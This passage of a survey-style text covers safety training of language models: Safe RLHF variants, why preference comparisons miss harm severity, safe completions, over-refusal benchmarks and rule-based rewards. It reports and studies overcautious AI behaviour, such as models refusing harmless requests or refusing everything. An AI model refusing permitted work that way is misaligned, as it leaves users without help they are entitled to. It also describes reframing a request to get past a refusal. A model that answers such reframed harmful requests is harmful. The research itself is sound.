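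Other researchers think Safe RLHF makes models too cautious. Liang, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Helpfulness-Harmlessness Alignment with Preference Vectors*, also object that it fixes the balance between the two qualities during training. Their alternative trains one model to be harmless and another to be harmful, then subtracts the second model's parameters from the first's. They do the same for helpfulness. Adding these differences to a base model shifts its behaviour, and a developer can choose the strength of each without retraining. GPT-4o scored the results:

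| Base model | Helpfulness, Safe RLHF | Helpfulness, preference vectors | Harmlessness, Safe RLHF | Harmlessness, preference vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 5.36 | 5.64 | 7.48 | 7.89 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5.94 | 6.09 | 8.44 | 8.04 |
| Mistral 7B | 3.40 | 4.97 | 8.47 | 7.36 |

The Mistral result fits the complaint about caution, although low helpfulness can also come from training that went badly. On Llama 3.1 8B, Safe RLHF was nearly as helpful as the alternative and more harmless. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) also avoids retraining by applying the trade-off between reward and cost while the model writes its reply.

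Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, address the risk that the average cost measured on a sample of replies falls below the limit by luck. During training, they add to this average a safety margin that grows with the spread of the costs. They then test the finished model on prompts held back from training and reject it unless they are confident that its true average cost is within the limit.

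With the allowed chance of failure set at 10%, none of 30 runs returned a model that broke the limit. If the true failure rate were 10%, 30 runs without a failure would happen only about 4% of the time. In a separate experiment with one run at each of five limits, the new method met all five, while Safe RLHF met 0, −4 and −7 but missed −9 and −12. GPT-4 preferred the new method's replies for harmlessness on 46% of 100 prompts and Safe RLHF's on 29%, with the rest tied. For helpfulness, it preferred the new method's on 55% and Safe RLHF's on 30%. The guarantee assumes that users keep sending the same kinds of prompts, but people looking for weaknesses will send different ones.

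It also depends on what a cost of zero means. Chittepu and colleagues say the label terms in the cost model's penalty artificially inflate the costs of harmful replies. They dropped those terms and trained the model on comparisons alone, which do not make zero the boundary between safe and unsafe. The method can therefore show with high confidence that average cost is below zero, but not that a reply with a cost of zero is acceptable. The win rates do not depend on this, because they come from GPT-4's direct comparisons. *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* (2025) also fits its cost model to comparisons and then sets a limit on the resulting costs.

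A developer who trains a cost model with safety labels still has to decide how much harm to accept. *When Safety Becomes An Outlier* (2026) uses a cost model to sort replies before building training pairs. It moves the cut-off from zero to a small positive number, so some replies that the original cut-off would have marked unsafe now count as safe.

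## Can comparisons tell a minor harm from a grave one?

A safety label classes a rude joke and a recipe for nerve gas together as unsafe. Comparisons don't supply the missing degrees of harm, even though reward models learn scores from them with gaps of different sizes. A comparison contains only ordinal information, meaning the order of two replies, while severity requires cardinal information, which also includes the distance between them. In a race, for example, the finishing order doesn't show how far apart the runners were, so you need their times.

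Suppose 100 judges compare a rude joke with a polite reply to the same request, and 95 find the joke worse. Another 100 compare detailed instructions for building a weapon with a refusal, and 95 find the instructions worse. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the gap in scores is the same for both pairs:

gap = log(0.95 / 0.05) = log 19 ≈ 2.9

The gap measures how widely judges agree, so a minor harm that nearly everyone notices can produce a larger gap than a grave harm that many miss. If 99 of 100 judges object to a swear word, the gap is 4.6. If two sets of weapon instructions differ in one technical detail that makes only the second set work, and 60 of 100 judges notice, the gap is 0.4.

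### Would more comparisons reveal the size?

People make fewer mistakes when a difference is large, so with enough judges the share who pick the better reply might reveal how much better it is. This requires judges' errors to be equally large everywhere. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, spell out the assumption. Each judge perceives a reply's true score plus a personal bias, and the difference between the two biases follows the same logistic curve for every prompt and every pair of replies. If the spread of that curve varies instead, the formula becomes:

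P(better reply chosen) = 1 / (1 + e^(−true difference / spread of errors))

Choices then reveal only the ratio of the difference to the spread. With invented numbers, the two pairs might look like this:

| Pair | True difference in harm | Spread of errors | Ratio | Judges who agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rude joke and polite reply | 1 | 0.34 | 2.9 | 95% |
| Weapon instructions and refusal | 100 | 34 | 2.9 | 95% |

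Judges' views of the weapon could easily vary more, if one imagines a hobbyist and another a massacre. More votes on these two pairs would only confirm the 95%. To find out which harm is graver, someone would have to ask judges whether the joke is worse than the instructions, but standard datasets compare only replies to the same prompt. Sun and colleagues see no inherent advantage in that restriction and argue that comparing across prompts can produce better reward models. Such comparisons could at least rank jokes, scams and weapons by severity.

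Careless mistakes also limit what we can learn from agreement. If one answer in ten is random, as Christiano and colleagues assumed, half of those will be wrong and agreement cannot exceed 95%. Both pairs in the example may have reached that limit.

Even if the errors behave as assumed, the units are a matter of choice. The Bradley–Terry formula has an equivalent form in which each reply has a positive value, equal to e^score:

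P(A chosen over B) = value of A / (value of A + value of B)

A probability of 95% means that one value is 19 times the other, but the values could be 19 and 1, which differ by 18, or 1,900 and 100, which differ by 1,800. The choices do not show whether a reply's true quality corresponds to its score or to its value. Zhao, Dai and Awasthi prove in *The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training* (2025) that if quality corresponds to the value, even unlimited comparisons can lead to a model far worse than the best one available.

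Economists have the same difficulty with noisy choices. According to *Time will tell* (Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer, 2021), inferring preferences from such choices requires assumptions about the noise, though data on how long people take to choose can sometimes replace them. For harm, a fast choice may only mean that the difference was easy to see, as with the rude joke.

Developers rarely have enough votes to try any of this. A typical dataset compares each reply only once, and one comparison can't show whether 60% or 95% of people would agree. Reward models have to estimate agreement from similar pairs in the data.

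### When the order is enough

Sun and colleagues argue that a reward model only needs to rank replies in the right order, because that is enough to pick the best of several replies to one prompt. How much better one reply is than another starts to matter when training improves some replies at the expense of others.

In *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, Whitfill and Slocum (2025) tracked 100 test examples while training a model with direct preference optimization. The average improved, but 27% of the examples ended up worse than they started. Because the method used only comparisons, it had no information about which of those losses mattered.

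Whitfill and Slocum also prove that no method using only such comparisons can always find the model a developer most wants. To illustrate their proof, suppose chatbot A tells the rude joke but refuses to explain the weapon, while chatbot B tells a polite joke but explains the weapon. One developer cares most about weapons, and another cares most about manners. They agree on which reply to each prompt is better, so they supply identical comparisons, in which each chatbot wins once. Any such method must therefore pick the same chatbot for both developers, and one of them gets the wrong one.

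The proof holds only if no third chatbot is both polite and safe. If training can produce one, comparisons are enough to identify it. The proof also covers only comparisons between replies to the same prompt. It doesn't cover asking the developers which of the two faults is worse, which would settle the matter.

Zhao, Dai and Awasthi think the lack of cardinal information hurts reasoning training more than safety training, where RLHF has a good record. They point to a theoretical result that a small number of absolute scores can make up for most of what comparisons leave out. Flagging especially poor replies might be enough.

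### Asking what an improvement is worth

Some developers ask judges how strongly they prefer a reply, as Meta did for Llama 2's margin, but the top grade, "significantly better", could apply to both the joke and the weapon. Whitfill and Slocum instead asked five annotators how much they would hypothetically pay to replace the worse reply in a pair with the better one. They used money because $5 is worth five times as much as $1, whereas a rating of 5 is not necessarily five times as good as a rating of 1. The annotators made more than 25,000 of these judgments on conversations from Chatbot Arena and the HH dataset, and reported that each took about 6–10% longer than a plain comparison.

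The researchers rescaled each person's amounts to a common spread, then trained on a different penalty:

penalty = (score of better reply − score of worse reply − amount offered)²

If someone would pay 5 units for one improvement and 1 for another, training now aims for a gap five times as large for the first. One of the highest amounts, 6.34 after rescaling, was for a proper answer about data structures in place of a spreadsheet error message. An annotator offered only 0.13 for a more formal explanation of "nuclear family".

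To test whether the amounts helped, the researchers built pairs of models that differed on only three prompts, so that people could say which model they preferred overall. Across 401 cases, training on the amounts favoured the preferred model 90% of the time, compared with 83% for training on plain choices. In the 48 cases where the two methods disagreed, training on the amounts favoured the preferred model 92% of the time, and training on plain choices 33%.

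The gains were smaller when they trained a full chatbot model:

| Test on held-out pairs | Trained on choices | Trained on amounts |
|---|---|---|
| Picks the preferred reply | 51.1% | 51.6% |
| Same, weighted by amount offered | 52.8% | 56.7% |
| Pairs that differ in substance | 44.8% | 47.2% |
| Pairs that differ in style | 66.7% | 55.6% |

The model trained on amounts was no better overall, but it did better where people cared more and worse on style, as one would expect if knowing how strongly people prefer a reply shifts training toward what matters more to them. These judgments are about general quality, though, and for harm the person paying is often not the person at risk. A user who wants weapon instructions would pay to get them. A developer would have to ask what an improvement is worth to everyone it affects, which is much harder to answer.

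### Three levels of severity

PKU-SafeRLHF, the follow-up to BeaverTails, takes a more direct approach. Ji and colleagues labelled its 265,000 pairs for 19 categories of harm, from insults and copyright to human trafficking, and defined the three levels of severity as follows:

| Level | Possible harm | Response needed | Example from cybercrime |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slight discomfort or limited social impact | People can deal with it themselves | Online pranks |
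| Moderate | Serious damage to individuals, including death | Government or professional help | Hacking a small business's servers |
| Severe | Large-scale casualties, economic losses or environmental damage | National or international resources | Hacking vital national infrastructure |

Unlike a comparison, this scale allows a direct contrast between replies to different prompts. But it is coarse, since "moderate" covers harms from hacking a small firm to killing someone. The annotation guide even classes a plan to beat up a schoolmate with an iron rod as minor, because it is unlikely to threaten his life.

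The severity levels improved moderation, the filtering of conversations after a model has replied. The researchers trained a moderation model that told safe pairs from unsafe ones with 93% accuracy, compared with 88% for Meta's Llama Guard 2, although the new model had the advantage of training on this dataset's labels. It identified the severity level with 85% accuracy overall, finding 85% of the moderate cases but only 64% of the severe ones and 47% of the minor ones. Since it caught 94% of all unsafe pairs, it probably placed many of the severe cases it missed at a lower level. A developer could use such a model to block severe content and attach a warning to minor content, but some severe cases would probably get only the warning.

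The severity levels did not improve the chatbots that Ji and colleagues trained, because the cost model, as in Safe RLHF, used only yes-or-no labels and comparisons. But the model's scores agreed well with people's graded safety ratings, so the scores seem to partly reflect severity.

The levels also depend heavily on the subject of the request. In one example from the dataset, a user asks how to steal classified information from a government database. Both replies describe common hacking techniques in general terms, and both count as severe, although annotators judged the vaguer one less harmful.

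Some scales measure how fully a reply serves a harmful request but not how bad the outcome would be. The grading instructions in *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) give a reply 1 to 5 points for how fully it meets a harmful request, so a slur and working malware both get 5 if the user asked for them. *From Constitutions to Control* (2026) likewise bases its five-point harm scale on how far a reply serves the user's harmful goal. A measure of severity has to combine how bad the outcome would be with how much closer the reply brings it.

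### Rewarding help within safety limits

OpenAI built degrees of harm into the training reward. Its earlier models learned to judge from the prompt whether to comply or refuse, which made them sensitive to wording. For example, when a user asked for the exact current, battery and wiring needed to ignite a firework composition from a distance, in wording that read like an engineering exercise, OpenAI's o3 model answered in full. It refused when a user asked for the same information with "Tell me how to light a pyrogen at a distance".

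*From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) proposed judging the reply instead. A safe completion helps as far as the safety policy allows. OpenAI also rewrote its policy on wrongdoing so that a reply counts as unsafe if it would make a harmful act materially easier. A model may give an overview of how car thieves work, for example, but not targeted instructions. If the user states a clear intent to cause harm, the model should decline to give even general information.

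Training has two stages. In the first, a model reads the policy and decides whether to answer fully, give only general guidance, or decline and suggest alternatives. A second model removes unsafe examples, and the chatbot learns to imitate the rest, including the reasoning, without seeing the policy. The second stage is reinforcement learning with a simple formula:

reward = helpfulness × safety

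Both scores run from 0 to 1. Safety is 1 for a reply that fully complies with the policy, 0 for a severe or definite violation, and in between for borderline, less serious ones. A reply can earn a high helpfulness score by doing what the user asked, or by explaining a refusal well and offering a useful alternative. With invented scores, four replies to the firework question might compare as follows:

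| Reply | Helpfulness | Safety | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete specifications for the firing circuit | 1.0 | 0 | 0 |
| General explanation that includes one risky detail | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.40 |
| No specifications, but advice on safety standards, certified equipment and licensed technicians | 0.7 | 1.0 | 0.70 |
| "I can't help with that" | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.10 |

The third reply wins, as intended. Multiplying the scores also prevents great helpfulness from making up for a lack of safety, which could happen when DeepMind added the scores for Sparrow. But the risky general explanation scores four times as much as the flat refusal, so the formula can rank a reply with a small violation above one that is safe but unhelpful.

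The formula also doesn't distinguish degrees of harm among definite violations, where they matter most. Instructions for stealing a car and for spreading a deadly disease both score 0, as does a refusal with no helpfulness at all. Suppose one way of answering earns 1.0 nine times in ten and produces a definite violation the tenth time, while a more careful way always earns 0.7. The first has the higher average, 0.9, whether the violation concerns car theft or disease.

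### Less harmful mistakes

Yuan and colleagues tested the method on two pairs of models. In the controlled experiment, the models differed only in their safety training, with one trained to refuse and the other to give safe completions. The second pair was two production models, o3 and GPT-5 Thinking. OpenAI had trained GPT-5 Thinking with safe completions, but it also differed from o3 in many other ways. Each model answered about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users, four times per prompt.

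In the controlled experiment, safe-completion training made replies safer on dual-use prompts, which could serve either a legitimate or a harmful purpose, but made little difference to safety on harmless or malicious prompts. Among safe replies to malicious prompts, average helpfulness rose by more than a point on a four-point scale, because the model offered warnings or alternatives instead of only refusing. In the production comparison, GPT-5 Thinking's safety rate was 9 percentage points higher than o3's on dual-use prompts and 10 points higher on malicious ones.

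The researchers then had a language model grade how harmful the replies were, based on both the severity and the likelihood of the possible harm. In both comparisons, the safe-completion model's unsafe replies tended to be less harmful. The clearest figures come from 620 prompts related to biological risks, where 42.7% of o3's unsafe replies could cause moderate or high harm, compared with 14.7% of GPT-5 Thinking's (11.0% moderate and 3.7% high).

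These figures are shares of unsafe replies only, so a model could lower its figure by adding mild violations. That does not explain GPT-5 Thinking's result, because the model also produced fewer unsafe replies. It may matter in the controlled experiment, where the safe-completion model did slightly worse on malicious requests for help with wrongdoing, and the researchers believe the additional failures were mostly mild. On the biology prompts, the two controlled models were about equally safe, so much of GPT-5 Thinking's advantage in avoiding unsafe replies there may come from its other improvements.

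One human study used ratings to measure safety and comparisons to measure helpfulness. For each of 2,000 prompts about illicit behaviour, three to five reviewers saw replies from both models in a pair. They rated the safety of each reply separately, from 0 (unsafe) to 3 (safe), then chose the more helpful one or declared a tie. This let them mark both replies as unsafe and still say which was more useful. They judged safety for themselves, without seeing OpenAI's policy.

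| Model | Replies rated 2 or 3 for safety | Judged more helpful |
|---|---|---|
| Controlled, trained to refuse | 87% | 30% |
| Controlled, safe completions | 90% | 53% |
| o3 | 85% | 32% |
| GPT-5 Thinking | 90% | 56% |

The share of replies rated 0 for safety, the lowest rating, fell by a third in the controlled experiment and by half in the production comparison. This drop shows that fewer replies were clearly unsafe, and Yuan and colleagues take it as further evidence that the remaining mistakes are less severe. But a reply explaining shoplifting and a reply explaining poisoning could both be rated 0, so the evidence on severity comes mainly from the language model's grades.

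### Graded and flat penalties since 2025

Later tests suggest that answering in general terms is less safe than it sounds. In *OpenSafeIntent*, Uppaal, Lyu and colleagues (2026) wrote harmless, dual-use and malicious versions of 115 tasks and tested 20 models on them. On the dual-use versions, 58% of replies that discussed the risky topic only in general terms were unsafe, compared with 52% of direct answers and 19% of replies that first turned the request into a safer task and then gave concrete help. Models may keep their answers general on the riskiest questions, which could explain part of the difference. But a general answer can still reveal a weak point or a useful strategy, and a grader that looks only for step-by-step instructions would miss this.

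Uppaal and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.6 grade the severity of harm from 0 to 3, but reduced the grades to safe or unsafe before calculating their main results. As in OpenAI's formula, an unsafe reply received no credit for helpfulness. They checked Claude's severity grades against those of four people on 120 replies. On malicious prompts, Claude differed from the people's average by 0.21 points, about as much as one person differed from the others. On dual-use prompts, Claude differed by 0.78 points, compared with 0.56 for a person. Severity is therefore hardest to grade on the ambiguous requests that safe completions are meant to handle.

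Many recent training methods do not grade severity. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) gives every unsafe reply a cost of 1, including any reply with information someone could misuse. *Mitigating the Safety-utility Trade-off in LLM Alignment via Adaptive Safe Context Learning* (2026) gives every unsafe answer a safety reward of 0. *Towards Context-Invariant Safety Alignment for Large Language Models* (2026) assigns −1 to an unsafe reply, 1.25 to a safe one and 2.5 to one that is both safe and friendly. Making a safe reply friendly therefore adds 1.25 points, more than half the 2.25 points gained by replacing a bomb recipe with a safe reply.

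Penalizing every violation equally is easier to do consistently, and it avoids giving partial credit for minor ones. It is enough if training can eliminate violations altogether. But if some remain, equal penalties do nothing to make training remove the gravest first.

*Configurable Reward Model for Balanced Safety Alignment* uses comparisons to teach severity, but it compares the same reply under two guidelines instead of comparing two replies. The researchers had a language model divide each category of harm, such as violence, into narrower types and rank these by severity. The language model then wrote stricter and more lenient guidelines by banning more or fewer types, starting with the worst. The reward model learned which of two guidelines should make the reply count as safer. A reply that breaks even the lenient guideline is likely to involve one of the graver types. The researchers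 kept a pair only if they were confident that the stricter guideline caught more than 95% of what the lenient one did.

This training raised accuracy at ranking violations by severity from 58.3% to 76.2% on held-out pairs from one dataset. The test pairs came from the same procedure as the training pairs, so the result shows that the model learned this ranking, not that people would agree with it. The procedure also ranks types of harm only within a category, so it does not establish whether a given act of violence is worse than a given fraud.

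The researchers then trained chatbots with the same product of safety and helpfulness that OpenAI used. Their reward model achieved the best combined score in all five test settings, often because the replies became more helpful, though somewhat less safe. For a chatbot serving an Arab publisher, reinforcement learning with the new reward model gave a safety score of 0.77 and a helpfulness score of 4.75, compared with 0.92 and 3.80 when an ordinary Llama model supplied the safety reward. They did not report the severity of the remaining violations, so the lower safety score could reflect additional minor violations or additional grave ones.

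## Why did models refuse too much, and can rules teach a better refusal?

Anthropic's early models learned that declining to answer is nearly always the less harmful of two replies, and they became too cautious. At one stage of the project that produced the HH dataset, Bai and colleagues found that many of their models gave the same exaggerated response to anything remotely sensitive. For example, the models advised users who expressed any displeasure to seek therapy or other professional help. Such caution often leads to over-refusal, where a model declines a request it could have answered safely.

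### Why refusing was easy to learn

A model can probably get a very good harmlessness score on a red-teaming prompt with a reply such as "I can't answer that". It only has to recognise that the request is harmful, and the same reply then works whether the request is about a bank robbery, a racist joke or a bomb. Helpfulness takes more skill because every question needs its own answer. The scores during training fitted this explanation. Replies to red-teaming prompts reached the upper edge of the scores in the comparison data, while replies to ordinary requests stayed well within the usual range. Bai and colleagues concluded that they had trained too hard on harmlessness and not hard enough on helpfulness.

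More comparisons of the same kind would probably not have solved the problem. If refusing is the least harmful reply, a model that refuses has nothing left to improve. The researchers preferred a model that could explain why the request is harmful and perhaps try to talk the user out of it, which they nicknamed a "hostage negotiator". But workers who only have to say which reply is more harmful have little reason to rank such an explanation above a flat refusal.

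Such replies were also rare in the data, because red-teaming conversations continued from the worse reply. Picking the worse of two replies also identifies the better one, so the choice itself lost no information. But after the first turn, the data contained examples of what to avoid and hardly any of skilled answers.

Bai and colleagues partly fixed the excessive refusals by using a larger share of ordinary requests during reinforcement learning. For the longer term, they proposed having workers choose the better reply. This would reward skill and steer conversations towards better replies, though it would help less when both replies are bad. Constitutional AI later reduced evasiveness partly by having a model rewrite its bad replies.

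### How often do models refuse safe requests?

Röttger, Kirk and colleagues (2023) created *XSTest*, which Chehbouni and colleagues later used to test their models. It has 25 safe questions for each of ten types. Some use words with two meanings ("Where can I buy a can of coke?"), and others ask about violence in video games or sensitive historical events. It also has unsafe questions, which the researchers wrote by changing the safe ones as little as possible. For example, a question about killing a Python process (a running program) became one about killing a person.

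They read all the replies themselves and counted refusals of the safe questions:

| Model, 2023 | Fully refused | Partly refused |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B, original system prompt | 38.0% | 21.6% |
| Llama 2 70B, no system prompt | 14.0% | 15.6% |
| GPT-4 | 6.4% | 2.0% |
| Mistral 7B, no system prompt | 0.8% | 0.8% |
| Mistral 7B, safety system prompt | 9.6% | 9.2% |

A system prompt is a set of standing instructions that a model receives before the conversation. With its original system prompt, Llama 2 told the person looking for a can of coke that the request was harmful and illegal. It also fully refused 24 of the 25 questions whose context made them safe, such as how to kill someone in the game *Call of Duty*, even though it usually recognised the context. Meta dropped the system prompt after this and other criticism. Mistral's model hardly ever refused safe questions, but without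 a safety prompt it also answered even the most unsafe ones. GPT-4 had the best balance, refusing all but one of the unsafe questions.

Röttger and colleagues blame excessive refusals on oversensitivity to particular words and phrases. This fits Chehbouni and colleagues' finding that models trained on the HH dataset often refused safe questions that named certain ethnic groups.

Current models have almost solved XSTest, but newer tests still catch them out. Jordan (2026), in *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, put each question to six models once in August 2026. A reply counted as a refusal only if two AI judges from other companies agreed that it was one:

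| Model | XSTest | OR-Bench-Hard | FalseReject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.4% | 6.2% | 15.7% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.6% | 32.8% | 45.2% |
| GPT-5.6 sol | 0.8% | 9.9% | 26.3% |
| GPT-5 mini | 2.8% | 25.9% | 36.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.4% | 19.3% | 27.1% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.4% | 7.0% | 15.2% |

All the questions in these tests are labeled harmless. But questions close to the boundary between harmless and harmful are harder to label, so some of the refusals on the newer tests may be defensible.

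Refusal rates also depend on how refusals are counted. Some studies search for phrases that typically open a refusal. Across Jordan's whole collection of safe, controversial and harmful prompts, that method would have given GPT-5 mini a refusal rate of 32.8%, against 20.9% according to the judges, because the model often opens with a refusal and then answers. For Opus 5, the phrase search found only 7.0% where the judges found 11.5%, because the model words its refusals conversationally.

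Some over-refusal now comes from a provider's separate safety classifiers rather than the chatbot's own training. The table leaves out requests that these classifiers stopped before or during the reply. For Opus 5, a classifier blocked another 17.4% of the OR-Bench-Hard questions, nearly three times as many as the model itself refused. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, the model rarely refuses harmless requests about sensitive topics, but Fable 5.1's cybersecurity classifiers still block some harmless or borderline uses. A month earlier, Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) had announced an update that diverts about 85% fewer biology questions to a less capable model. Better comparisons or rules for training a chatbot would not change what a separate classifier blocks.

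Models that refuse more harmful requests still tend to refuse more harmless ones. *SSP-Bench* (2026) ranked models by how well they refused harmful prompts and by over-refusal, meaning how often they refused harmless ones. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.84, where 1 would mean the same order. Models in the Qwen 3.5 family scored 98–99% for safety but answered only 78–84% of harmless questions near the boundary with harmful ones. Over-refusal was most common on hate and discrimination, at 16.3% on average, and much rarer on illegal activities, at 3.3%.

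A high refusal rate does not show that a model refuses the right requests, however. *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) uses sets of three protein-design requests that describe similar tasks but name different targets. The requests in a set might ask for molecules that bind to an ordinary human protein, a protein from the tuberculosis bacterium, and a dangerous bacterial toxin. Refusal rates for 19 models ranged from 0.1% to 94.6%. Grok 4.20 was the best at separating risky from harmless requests, although it ranked only seventh by refusal rate. Claude Opus 4.7 separated them much less well than its predecessors and was no better at refusing the risky ones. The researchers suspect that a system around Anthropic's models was responsible, because 99.8% of those models' refusals carried the same policy code.

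Models that take audio as input can also refuse too much. In *AOR-Bench* (2026), which tests such models, the average over-refusal rate reached 66.2% for Gemini 2.5. Every model's rate fell when the recording came with a written description of the background.

### What makes a refusal good?

Models need to learn how to refuse as well as which requests to refuse. A good refusal is respectful, gives a reason where one would help, offers a safe alternative if there is one, and responds with care to a person in distress. Comparing two replies for harmlessness may reward none of these qualities, because a curt refusal and a kind one can be equally harmless.

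Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Let Them Down Easy!*, tested how people receive different refusals. Each of 480 Americans played a user in eight short exchanges, with a harmless motive in half of them and a malicious one in the other half. A request for classic jokes, for instance, might come from someone compiling a coffee-table book or from someone looking for jokes to turn against particular groups. After each reply, participants rated it on several seven-point scales:

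| Reply | What it does | How people received it |
|---|---|---|
| Flat refusal | Declines without a reason | Worst, especially for helpfulness, satisfaction and willingness to use the model again |
| Refusal with a reason | Declines and explains why | Better than a flat refusal, especially for openness |
| Redirection | Declines and offers related, safer information | Better than a flat refusal, but slightly worse than giving a reason |
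| Partial compliance | Gives general information without usable details | Best of the refusals, with less than half the negative effect of a flat refusal |
| Full compliance | Answers completely | Best overall |

People's motives made little difference to their ratings. What mattered most was whether the reply matched what they expected.

Zheng and colleagues conclude that developers should put more effort into writing thoughtful refusals and less into detecting bad intent. But participants preferred full answers even when playing someone with a malicious motive, so popularity cannot be the standard for a safe reply. The researchers defined partial compliance as a reply that appears cooperative but is deliberately vague, without saying that it is withholding anything. These replies also did well, but some people may have liked them because they didn't notice the refusal. Uppaal and colleagues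 found that general answers are not always safe either.

Reward models ranked the replies differently from the participants. Zheng and colleagues scored the five kinds of reply with five public reward models and with GPT-4o as a judge. Partial compliance often ranked last among the refusals, and several of the models ranked flat refusals first when the user had a malicious motive. A chatbot trained on these scores would learn to refuse in the ways people like least.

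In earlier research cited by *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026), people also found brief denials more frustrating and less useful than replies that explained or redirected. Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, had 599 people rate 18 replies each from a chatbot that never refused, refused occasionally or refused often. Giving a reason made people more satisfied with occasional refusals but not with frequent ones. The chatbot refused because it lacked reliable information, so people might react differently to refusals on safety grounds. If they react the same way, better wording cannot make up for refusing too often.

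Replies to people in distress also need their own test. Anthropic reported very low over-refusal for its Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models, but found that some of their replies to users discussing suicide and self-harm had become worse. It largely dealt with the problem by changing the system prompt on its own website.

### Turning a policy into yes-or-no questions

OpenAI tried to train such qualities directly. *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (Mu, Helyar and colleagues, 2024) begins with a problem in the company's own human data. In one experiment, annotators ranked replies to people who had mentioned self-harm, and some favoured replies that gave a US suicide hotline number. A model trained on these rankings would learn to give that number even to people in other countries, for whom it would be useless. Correcting this would mean relabelling the data or collecting more.

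Their alternative starts with two written policies. The content policy sorts requests into categories within four areas: erotic content, hate speech, criminal advice and self-harm. The behaviour policy then assigns one of three types of response to each category:

- **Hard refusal:** a short apology and a statement that the model cannot help, for requests such as how to make malware.
- **Soft refusal:** an empathetic reply that acknowledges the person's feelings and encourages them to seek help but gives no methods, for people who mention wanting to harm themselves.
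- **Comply:** a full answer, for harmless requests and for ones close to the boundary, such as classifying a hateful text or summarising a historical event.

The researchers broke each type of response down into yes-or-no statements about a reply, which they call propositions. There are 21 in all, including these:

| Statement about the reply | In a hard refusal | In a soft refusal |
|---|---|---|
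| Contains a short apology | Required | Not ranked |
| Clearly states that the model cannot comply | Required | Desired |
| Criticises the user's request or values | Unacceptable | Unacceptable |
| Adds anything beyond a brief refusal | Must be absent | Not ranked |
| Apologises in a way that acknowledges the user's feelings | Not ranked | Required |
| Gently encourages the user to seek help | Not ranked | Required |
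| Provides links or other resources | Not ranked | Better absent |
| Contains disallowed content | Worst outcome | Worst outcome |

A grader, a language model that checks a reply against written rules, judges each statement separately. Mu and colleagues found that language models are more accurate at narrow questions, such as whether a reply contains an apology, than at scoring a reply against a long policy. For each statement, the grader's probability of answering "yes" becomes a feature, one of the numbers in the reward. Other features are the estimated probabilities that the reply belongs to each of five classes, which are defined by combinations of the statements and range from "ideal" to "disallowed". Hard refusals have 20 features, soft refusals 23 and full answers 18.

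DeepMind's Sparrow also had rules for single replies, but people had to judge thousands of conversations against them. Mu and colleagues hand-labelled only 518 replies, which they used to improve the grader's instructions. Their largest grader judged 93.6% of the statements in this set correctly, and the smallest 43.8%.

The reward adds a weighted sum of these features to the score from an ordinary reward model, which had learned only from comparisons of helpfulness:

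total reward = helpfulness score + (weight 1 × feature 1) + (weight 2 × feature 2) + …

Developers can therefore change the refusal policy without retraining the helpfulness model.

### One refusal, step by step

Suppose a user asks how to make a bomb. The content policy classes this as a request for criminal advice, and the behaviour policy calls for a hard refusal. Reply A is "My apologies, but I cannot help with that request." Reply B also refuses but lectures the user about morality, and reply C gives instructions. With invented scores, only four of the 20 features, and weights of 0.5 for an apology, 1 for refusing, −1.5 for being judgmental and −3 for disallowed content, the calculation looks like this:

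| Reply | Helpfulness score | Apology | Refuses | Judgmental | Disallowed | Rule-based reward | Total reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: brief refusal | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 1.50 | 2.50 |
| B: lecture | 1.5 | 0.9 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.25 | 1.75 |
| C: instructions | 2.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.0 | −3.00 | −0.50 |

On helpfulness alone, the instructions would win. The rule-based reward puts the three replies in the right order.

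The weights come from a fitting step. For each prompt, a language model wrote four replies to order. For a request that calls for a hard refusal, these could be one perfect refusal, two with faults such as a judgmental tone, and one with the disallowed content. The policy determined how the four should rank. The researchers then chose the weights that gave the lowest penalty, called a hinge loss, over all the pairs:

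penalty = max(0, 1 + total reward of worse reply − total reward of better reply)

The penalty is zero once the better reply leads by at least 1 point. In the example, A leads C by 3 points and B leads C by 2.25, so neither pair has a penalty. But A leads B by only 0.75, which gives a penalty of 1 + 1.75 − 2.50 = 0.25. Changing the weight for being judgmental from −1.5 to −2 lowers B's total to 1.35, which removes the penalty.

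Comparisons therefore still play a part, but nobody has to choose between two replies. The written policy determines how replies are ranked, and the comparisons only set about 20 weights, which takes a couple of minutes on a laptop. Around 300 prompts per category were enough. The comparisons still don't capture severity, because the required lead in score is 1 point whether the disallowed reply contains a slur or a working bomb recipe.

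### The model that refused everything

To test the method, Mu and colleagues also trained a model on human safety data. The annotators knew the policies and had spent months labelling similar prompts. For each prompt, they collected four replies, rated them from 1 to 7 and supplied an ideal one. The researchers converted the ratings into comparisons and trained a reward model on these and the helpfulness data.

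The first model trained this way had a perfect safety score, but it refused every harmless request in the evaluation. This happened because only about a third of the comparison data on harmless requests included a refusal as a bad reply, so across the safety data, good refusals outnumbered bad ones three to one. As a result, the reward model gave refusals of harmless requests almost the same score as helpful answers, even though safety data made up only 1% of its training set.

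Bai and colleagues had run into a similar problem, since red-teaming comparisons seldom give a model a reason not to refuse. Mu and colleagues corrected their human data by adding a refusal as a bad reply to every harmless request, and used the corrected data for the comparison below. Rule-based rewards avoid this problem because the grader checks each new reply during reinforcement learning. If the model refuses a harmless request, it loses reward even if no one has collected a similar example.

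### Fewer refusals, slightly less safety

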